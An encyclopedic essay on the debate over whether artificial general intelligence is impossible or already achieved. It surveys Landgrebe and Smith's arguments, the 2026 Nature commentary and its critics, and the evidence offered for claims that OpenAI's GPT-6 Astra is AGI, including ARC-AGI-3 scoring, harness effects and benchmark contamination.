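The main published reply comes from William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), he distinguishes two claims that the book conflates. The "epistemic cannot" means that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, while the "logical cannot" means that no such method can exist. Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical claim but that their evidence supports only the epistemic one. For instance, they write that language does not fit "any known type of mathematical model".

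The book gives Turing's halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If such a program existed, someone could use it to build another that stops exactly when the first predicts it won't, which is a contradiction. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. They accept that mathematicians will invent new kinds of model, but say this task would need a bigger advance than calculus, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no such advance will come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority.

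Rapaport's other main objection is that an imperfect model may be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport would ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, who offer no proof either. He adds that people also act on partial models, because anyone who tried to account for everything would be too overwhelmed to act. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to showing that no ladder can reach the moon, which does not rule out rockets.

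Landgrebe and Smith replied that Rapaport had misread them, since they never said that an emulation had to be perfect. They argued that nobody knows how to emulate intelligence at *any* level of exactness, even the intelligence of a parrot solving an unfamiliar problem while looking for food. They added that the blood flow that keeps neurons working is turbulent, and that nobody can model turbulence properly.

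This reply removes the demand for perfection, but "nobody knows how" is still the epistemic claim. Turbulence is also a poor example for them. Physicists have no general solution to the equations for turbulent flow, but for more than a century engineers have used approximations and wind tunnels to build aircraft that fly through turbulent air. Still, Rapaport's rocket is only an analogy and gives no reason to expect that anyone will build an AGI.

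### What would count against "never"

Landgrebe and Smith claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI, and they describe this claim as "modal and universal". They discuss audits that found serious flaws in well-known benchmarks, but concede that these flaws do not show that AGI is impossible. They also complain that their opponents have no evidence that anyone could obtain the necessary models. That is a fair complaint against someone who says AGI is feasible, but it cannot support the claim that AGI is impossible, for which Landgrebe and Smith bear the burden of proof.

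An earlier version of their argument, in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019), was easier to test. They argued that AGI requires the ability to hold a conversation, and that no machine could master human dialogue "in its full generality" because conversations vary too much for anyone ever to collect enough training data. By their standard, an AGI would have to discuss an open-ended range of topics without the person having to make any special effort.

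Language models have since passed short Turing tests. This is evidence against the reasoning behind the 2019 claim, though it does not refute the claim outright. That reasoning gave little cause to expect that training on text would achieve this much. The 2026 essay grants that language models are good partial models of syntax, the rules of grammar. But correct grammar alone would not have been enough to pass the tests, since interrogators would have noticed grammatical sentences that made no sense.

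Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail if testers use data that developers kept out of training, renew it continually and prevent anyone from tuning a system to the test. They argue that machines cannot cope with sequences of words or symbols that were absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. As the estimate for Block's lookup table implies, nearly every conversation of even 500 characters is new, and language models handle such conversations all the time. If Landgrebe and Smith mean only sequences that differ in some deeper way from the training data, they need to say in advance how to measure the difference. Otherwise they could explain away any success by saying that the test resembled the training data after all.

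A fairer test would compare machines with people in a setting that keeps changing. For example, a machine and people with the same information might run similar small shops for several years, while suppliers, prices and regulations changed in ways nobody had foreseen when the machine was trained. If machines did as well as people in many different jobs like this, they would meet the book's definition of AGI, and the argument would be wrong even if nobody could say which step had failed. If they did much worse, this would support the prediction about current methods, but it would not show that every later method must fail.

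## The 2026 argument that language models already have general intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith say that no machine will ever have general intelligence, so a single machine that has it would prove them wrong. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February 2026, argued that the leading language models already had general intelligence by any reasonable standard. The paper was written by four American academics, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran Turing tests with Jones), and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. If they are right, people have already built AGI, which settles the dispute over whether it can be built, at least for AGI as they define it.

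### Breadth, depth and three levels of evidence

The 2026 argument starts from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. It then defines general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of ability. Breadth means ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in each. The argument sets no exact threshold for "sufficient" and relies on clear cases. People have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator lacks it even though it calculates better than anyone.

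On this account, general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a mind that works like a human's, or superhuman ability. In an article for the University of California, Johnson quotes Chen as saying that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

The evidence comes in three levels:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
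- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues credit current models with the first two levels. They do not think the third is necessary, because hardly any human being reaches it. They also answer a series of objections, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes from the commentary:

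| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Models "hallucinate", stating falsehoods with confidence | People have false memories and also assert them confidently |
| Models need far more examples than a child | A chess master who needed ten years plays as well as one who needed a single year |
| Models have no body | People would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio |
| Models have no goals of their own | An oracle that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would be intelligent |
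| Models have no model of the world | Having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different |

### Judging machines as people judge each other

Like Turing, Chen and colleagues want to judge machines as people judge each other, by inferring understanding from conversation and behaviour. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. It involves listing the possible explanations for an observation, considering how well each accounts for it and how plausible each was beforehand, and accepting the best. A doctor who sees a fever, a rash and white spots inside a child's cheeks diagnoses measles without seeing the virus, but she will be wrong if the real cause is an illness she didn't consider.

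When a language model answers a hard question well, general intelligence has at least four rivals:

- The model has memorised the answer, or one very like it.
- Its developers trained it on similar tests, so its score overstates what it can do elsewhere.
- It has learned patterns that work on familiar problems and break down on new ones.
- People did part of the work by choosing a suitable problem and throwing away the bad answers.

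Most of these explanations are unlikely from the start for a person sitting an exam without a phone, as the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out in the comments at Daily Nous. He says that an inference to the best explanation must use all the available information, including the fact that engineers built the machine to produce such answers. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, he writes, but should stop relying on a glance after learning that many people have been making convincing fakes.

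Suppose that 99% of real apples and 90% of wax ones look right at a glance. In a supermarket where one apple in 10,000 is wax, an apple that looks right has a 99.99% chance of being real. In a theatre's prop store where 99 apples in 100 are wax, the chance is about 1%. Maudlin is therefore right that treating people and machines differently need not be a bias.

But the shopper can also take a bite. If 99% of real apples taste like apple and only 0.1% of wax ones do, then even in the prop store, an apple that tastes right has about a 91% chance of being real. Better evidence about behaviour can overcome a low prior. Maudlin denies this for intelligence. When another commenter asked whether any performance could be enough by itself, he said no, because a lookup table like Ned Block's could produce the same output. He added that the table's impossible size is irrelevant.

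That is right about what intelligence *means*, but not about what best explains a real computer's output. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can do well without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the commentary denies.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) bases a similar objection on the different origins of human minds and language models. Human minds are natural, nobody fully understands how they work, and people formed the concept of intelligence from them. Language models are artefacts that work by a known principle, the statistical prediction of the next piece of text. He argues that this principle already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. He does not call AGI impossible, but he says that establishing it would require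 evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for what it does.

No program could supply that evidence, because its code and inputs account for everything it does. People couldn't supply it either if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, yet nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Explaining how something works doesn't show that it lacks an ability. For example, Deep Blue's circuits fully explain its moves, but it still played chess better than Kasparov.

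The known principle also explains less than the letter suggests. "Predict the next piece of text" describes what developers trained the model to do, not the methods it learned. Similarly, knowing that natural selection favoured people who left descendants does not explain how a person does long division. Bergen says in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful". Researchers have found some of the learned methods. A philosopher in the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) points to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will follow again. This works for made-up words that the model has never seen, so it is a general procedure and not a stored phrase. However, the procedure is very simple, and finding it falls far short of showing that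 the model has general intelligence.

Only the worry about imitation remains from Vannacci's objection. Intelligent people wrote the text that models learn from, so a model might give an intelligent answer only because a person once gave it. The remedy is to ask models questions that nobody has answered.

### Familiar tests and unfamiliar problems

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of another letter to *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that current models do worst where they cannot rely on imitation. They accept that a generally intelligent system would probably score well on benchmarks, but deny that a high score shows general intelligence. One of their examples is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that some people credited with passing the Turing test in 2014. It posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave judges a reason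 to excuse its bad English and ignorance.

Their medical evidence is more troubling. In one study, models kept much of their accuracy on medical questions when key inputs were missing, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions. A system that picks the right diagnosis without the X-ray must be using other clues, perhaps in the wording. It might do badly in a hospital, where patients' symptoms don't come in the form of exam questions.

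They also cite a comparison of how people and models rate the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts on easy cases, which hid a difference on harder ones. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even if the input described the matter as uncertain.

Chen and colleagues could answer that a trick might explain one good score, but it would take many tricks to explain good scores in mathematics, law, translation and programming. This answer is weaker if the scores could all be misleading for the same reason. If ten tests each had an independent 30% chance of giving an inflated score, the chance that all ten did would be about six in a million. But if a single practice, such as training on questions like those in the tests, inflated either all of the scores or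 none, the chance would still be 30%.

Open problems in mathematics avoid much of this difficulty, because a solution nobody has found can't be in the training data. Models have produced correct proofs for some of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues respond that some of those problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that the proofs mostly come from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques.

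That is a good reason not to rate the models as superhuman, but a poor reason to rate them below human level, because most published mathematics also applies known techniques to new cases. The broader criticism that models only interpolate, or fill in gaps between things they have seen, has a similar weakness. The same philosopher at Leiter Reports explains that almost any new input to a large network is outside the range of its training examples in a strict mathematical sense, so critics need to specify what kind of novelty they mean.

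The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. It includes an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is only a forecast, and firms can take decades to reorganise around a useful invention. American factories had electric motors in the 1880s, but their main productivity gains came in the 1920s.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, makes a different complaint about testing. Engineers design language models to produce text that looks thoughtful, so he considers it circular to treat that text as evidence of thought. The objection is strong for conversation, because developers who reward a model whenever people like its answers will get likeable answers whether or not the model understands them. It is much weaker where success doesn't depend on an impression, as with working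 code or a proof that an independent program has checked line by line. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or fails to run, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

### Retreats and corrections

Chen and colleagues also complain that whenever a machine does something that was supposed to need intelligence, sceptics ask for something else. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite accusation, that believers have weakened the definition of AGI until existing systems fit it.

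Changing a criterion for intelligence is sometimes right. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but it could do nothing except play chess. Even people who expect machines to think agree that Deep Blue didn't, so dropping chess as a criterion corrected a mistake.

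Knowing when a criterion was chosen helps to show whether it corrects an earlier one or only avoids conceding the point. Suppose a system passes fifteen of twenty plausible tests. Sceptics and believers who choose a test after seeing the results can always find one that supports their view, so they learn nothing from it. If they agree on a test beforehand, without knowing which ones the system can pass, the system has a 75% chance of passing, and the result can prove one side wrong.

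A criterion for intelligence published after a system has passed the old one may still be sound if its supporters can show that the old one let through a system everybody regards as unintelligent. They should also check that ordinary people would pass the new criterion, and say what result would satisfy them. Searle rejected the Turing test in 1980, long before GPT-4.5 did so well on it, so his followers have not changed position. Someone who endorsed the test until 2025 and now rejects it should give a reason, and ELIZA's respectable score is a fairly good one.

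By this standard, the demand for robustness is not a retreat. Quattrociocchi and colleagues trace it to a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also cite a definition that Dan Hendrycks and others published in October 2025, four months before the commentary. It compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten kinds of ability. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 about 57%, and neither received any credit for storing long-term memories. But those scores come from a battery of tests, so anyone who relies on them accepts that well-chosen tests can measure progress towards AGI.

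They oversimplify the history of the term by treating economic definitions of AGI as recent. There was never a single original standard. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed testing for human-level AI by how many paid jobs a machine could do.

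Chen and colleagues also proposed their three levels after models had already reached the first two. Their reason for not requiring the third doesn't depend on the results, because a standard that excludes nearly all people cannot be a standard for human-level intelligence. But readers still cannot tell whether they would have drawn the same lines in 2020. Committing to criteria in advance would help, as Marcus did when he agreed on a list of tasks for AI with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

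### Disputes over facts and over the word

Some of the remaining disagreements, including the one over hallucination, are about what the machines can do. A commenter at Daily Nous accepts that people make mistakes too, but says that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which of her answers are shaky, whereas a language model's errors are "completely unpredictable". Researchers can test this by asking a system how confident it is and counting how often it is right. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2023, the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before its final training as an assistant, but less closely afterward. "Completely unpredictable" was therefore too strong, but the fact that people also make mistakes does not show that models know their limits as well as people do.

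A claim in Scientific American that a language model cannot check its output against the world is also empirical, and it is false of systems that can run the code they write and read the error messages. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set up their tasks and correct the results. Those claims described the systems of early 2026 and need to be tested again on each new system.

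The answer about slow learning mixes the two kinds of question. A chess master who took ten years to learn may play as well as one who took one year. But much human work involves learning new things on the job, and an employee who needs ten years to learn the company's software cannot do that job. For such tasks, speed of learning is part of the ability, which is why tests such as ARC-AGI-3 put systems into unfamiliar games.

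The commentary's example of an imaginary alien that communicates by radio can't settle whether general intelligence requires a body. The commentary also mentions the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated through text and synthesised speech, but he had grown up with a working body, so his case shows only that a person can keep general intelligence after losing movement. Whether anything can acquire it without ever having moved is a factual question, and language models may be the best evidence on it. Whether motor skill itself counts as cognitive depends on how "cognitive" is defined. The philosopher Daniel Story points out at Daily Nous that the commentary first defines AGI by what people can do and then calls it a bias to include what they do with their bodies.

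The dispute over autonomy is also mostly about definitions. Both sides agree that the models of early 2026 did not set their own goals. Quattrociocchi and colleagues count autonomous pursuit of goals among the original criteria for AGI, while Chen and colleagues say that an oracle, which only answers questions, would not need autonomy to qualify. Legg and Hutter's definition falls in between, since it requires an agent to achieve goals but allows someone else to supply them.

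The hardest disagreement is about whether intelligence is a matter of ability at all. Salvaggio blames functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that anything that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. That assumption is closer to behaviourism. Functionalists define a mental state by its role, including its connections with other internal states, so they can deny that Block's table is intelligent however well it converses. A functionalist could likewise accept all the commentary's claims about behaviour and still want to know how the models produce it.

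The philosopher Edward Feser would not be satisfied even then. In a 2019 blog post, he discussed Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Feser argued that the remark may be true about what an audience can detect, but a perfect conjuring trick is still a trick, and a machine that nobody can tell from an intelligent one may still only simulate intelligence. His argument, like Searle's, is about whether a machine has a mind rather than what it can do, so test scores cannot settle it.

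*Turing cycles* suggests that the question is badly posed, because human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, and models may have it in one sense and lack it in another. The blog post adds that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of robots from films. The slip affects what the argument proves about feasibility. A system with broad, expert-level ability in written tasks existed by February 2026, so people can build one. This does not show that they can build a system that stays reliable in unfamiliar conditions or learns a new job as quickly as a person does. Someone who means either of these by AGI can reasonably ask for a separate demonstration.

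## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

Seven months after the *Nature* commentary, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim for the company's model GPT-6 Astra. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that he ended a press briefing on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released the model, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote online that "AGI has arrived".

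Brockman was tentative at the briefing. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him as saying that people will look back and date AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". He went further in an interview, saying, "I do think we're there". AGI Society, a researchers' association, quotes that remark in its 10 September review, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), and points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold.

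Fortune (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. An incentive wouldn't make Huang's claim false, but the claim is almost no evidence if he would have made it whether or not Astra qualified. He had already declared AGI once in 2026. According to R&D World, he meant on that occasion an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

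OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also has a test of professional tasks, GDPval, but reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the definition because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If a country began to pay people for looking after their elderly parents, a system could stop being AGI under this definition even though the system hadn't changed.

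The answer is different under other definitions of AGI. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel were among the researchers who first promoted the idea of AGI. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Goertzel says that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. He means this as a criticism, but it fairly describes a machine with human-level ability, at least on the tasks he gave it.

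### The evidence in September

AGI Society says that no test for AGI is generally accepted, so it compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed. The results it lists include these:

| Test | What the system has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
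| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional assignments with several steps | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |

These scores show unusual breadth, but without human results on the same tasks, nobody can tell whether 59.3% is above or below what a professional would score.

Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence. AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Other proposals need a robot or a long trial. In the Coffee Test, a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee, and in the Robot Student Test it enrols at a university and earns a degree. Astra has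 not failed the tests that nobody has run on it, but those tests cannot support the claim that it is AGI.

AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Within days of the announcement, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only put it into a form that a computer could check.

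### Games without instructions

Brockman relied heavily on one test, ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test therefore measures how quickly a system learns something new, one of the abilities that critics of the *Nature* commentary found missing.

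Each task is a small computer game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a square. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so the player has to experiment to work out what the moves do, guess what counts as winning and then plan. The levels get harder and require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

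The foundation recruited 486 members of the public to try candidate games. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who attempted it finished every level. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person solved them all.

A system's score depends on how many actions it needs:

1. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline.
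2. It divides the baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25% for the level. The run ends at five times the human figure.
3. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a system that finishes only the first three, as efficiently as people do, scores 6/15 = 40%.
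4. The final score is the average over all the games. Small bonuses for beating the baseline cannot make up for unfinished levels.

The best score at launch was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A system would get that score if it finished the easy first level in about one of every thirteen five-level games and nothing else. The record then rose to 7.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, in July, to 30.2% with Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how the foundation ran it.

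### Two scores for one model

The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what information it keeps from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories, a step called compaction.

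OpenAI had argued for both features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company found that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 43 pictures of the grid at one character per square. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

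The foundation ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's 99.9% is the best of six runs, but the worst was 96.7%, so reporting the best one makes little difference. The choice of comparison matters much more, because many reports set the 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage did this, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison.

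ARC Prize says that the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a claim about what people have managed to build, because customers can use those features and the human testers remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next. A clever person with severe amnesia might also do badly at these games. ARC Prize nevertheless believes a future AGI should be able to solve them under the Standard conditions.

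Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. Before the launch, a team at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but stayed at 0% on another. When people who know the games write strategies into the harness, part of the score is due to them. The Provider Adapter contains no advice about the games, so this objection does not apply to Astra's 99.9%. A newer harness suggests that Astra may not have been unique, though. Its maker, Strands Agents, reports that it raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%.

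Even 62.7% may be better than an ordinary person would do. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones the foundation used for Astra. People who gave up on a level scored nothing for it, and the efficiency baseline excludes them. Some of them may not have tried hard, since the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes out of the roughly 20 they were allowed.

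With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. This was consistent with its statement at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and much of what people do has neither. For example, an employee who has to decide which of a firm's problems to work on gets no clear signal that she has succeeded. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales adds that the test covers only one part of intelligence. He would be amazed if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. That is easy to check, and his objection would be stronger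 if he had named a task that Astra cannot do.

Later results support ARC Prize's caution. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, and ARC Prize's *Results* list its score on ARC-AGI-3 as 100%. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites OpenAI figures from a test of financial analysis with real spreadsheets and reports. For 62.5% of the questions, the model was correct on all five attempts, so a firm that needed the right answer every time would still have to check its work.

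### Leaks, faulty tests and tuning

A high score is good evidence of an ability only if a system without that ability would probably score lower. But such a system may score just as high if the answers leaked into its training data or its developer trained it on imitations of the test. Faulty marking can also make scores too high or too low.

OpenAI found two of these problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real projects. A model receives a description of a bug and writes a fix, which automatic tests then check. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training. The two problems make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix will pass tests that may reject a different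 but correct one. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Faulty marking is unlikely to explain Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. People finished every game, which rules out impossible ones. The foundation also ran programs that pressed keys at random, and aimed to reject any level that they solved more than once in 10,000 tries. (It made an exception for opening levels, which are easy on purpose.)

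Leaked answers are a problem for the 25 public games. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves, and it excludes these games from its official results. Astra's scores come from 55 unpublished games. These are only "semi-private" because the foundation has to send them through a company's servers to test that company's models. A leak is therefore possible, but nobody has produced evidence of one. The foundation guards another 55 games more closely, and they would provide a check if it could run Astra on them without using OpenAI's servers.

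Tuning is much harder to rule out. The foundation believes that developers trained their models, intentionally or not, on huge numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. When it ran Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one of those tests, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt had not mentioned that numbering. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, so practice on copies of the public games should help less. A company could still invent thousands of games that come without instructions and train a model on them. The model would then have learned a somewhat general skill, but only for small puzzle games.

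DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first ARC-AGI test and 78.1% on the second in October, but only 5.81% on the third. Success at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle therefore doesn't always carry over to the next, and Astra's might not either. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its broad index of intelligence at launch, the same score as its predecessor. A large improvement in general learning ability would probably have raised that score. But Astra tied for first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a harder version of the index a few days later, so the evidence from the index is mixed.

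By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 99.09% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 97.72%. With models from three companies scoring near the maximum, the test can no longer separate the best ones. Testing them on new games in a different format, written after the models finished training, would show how much of their skill is general.

Careless reporting of results can mislead readers even when the test is sound. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five figures had changed after publication, according to The Next Web. Astra's rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs, which is a good reason to publish the range, as ARC Prize did.

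### Ten tasks agreed in advance

Because Brockman and Huang named no test, critics could choose one after seeing the results, and so could supporters. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, avoided this on 30 December 2024 by making a bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and answer questions about it without inventing anything.
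2. Do much the same for a new novel, including what it leaves unstated.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the quality found in the *New York Times*, without false statements.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of faultless code from a plain-language description.
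7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 10/11 (about 91%). He accepted the odds to show his confidence, and according to the announcement, readers should not infer Marcus's view from them. A panel that both men accept will decide who wins. Developers may adapt a system to a task at modest cost, around a million dollars of computing and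 ten weeks of one person's work, but may not use ten completely separate systems. The list leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

The bet is still open. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing, when Astra came out, that no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks as far as he knew. An automated news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that he said a few days later that Astra met one or two. Neither count is official because the panel has not ruled.

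Astra's results bear most directly on the fourth and tenth tasks. Its success at ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that it can learn new games, but those games are puzzles on a grid, and the fourth task covers "almost any" video game, including fast ones with realistic scenes. For the tenth task, Astra helped to put the Navier–Stokes proof into checkable form, but the bet, as later clarified, requires success on 20 papers out of 20. A system that handled 97% of papers correctly would succeed on all 20 only about 54% of the time.

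Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks test the limits of the most proficient humans. A system that did all the others would still need two of those four to reach eight, and hardly any person could do two of them. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* complains that Marcus has shifted the debate towards superintelligence. The complaint is fair if Marcus treats the list as a minimum requirement for AGI. In the bet, however, he and Brundage say only that eight successes would be *strong evidence* of generality. Falling short is much weaker evidence against it, since a person who cannot write a prize-winning novel may still be generally intelligent.

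Forrester, a research and consulting firm, also wrote down its criteria in advance, in August 2025, and says that by those criteria AGI is here but "just barely competent". Setting criteria in advance stops people from adjusting them to suit the result, but people can still choose different criteria. The bet can settle the burden of proof between Marcus and Brundage because both accepted its terms. Brockman and Huang have not accepted any such terms, so they still have to say what they mean by AGI and show that Astra meets that definition.

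### The standard of an educated adult

The ten-part definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, avoids the problem with prizes. An ordinary educated person would do well on it, so a system that falls far short lacks something such people have. Hendrycks and colleagues also published the definition eleven months before Astra, so they could not have designed it to exclude that model.

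ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests one of the ten abilities, reasoning about new problems. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, so a perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 would earn at most ten points out of a hundred. Another of the ten is storing long-term memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero. The Provider Adapter does not supply this ability. It preserves Astra's reasoning during a game, whereas a person who learns a game on Monday can still play it on Friday without notes.
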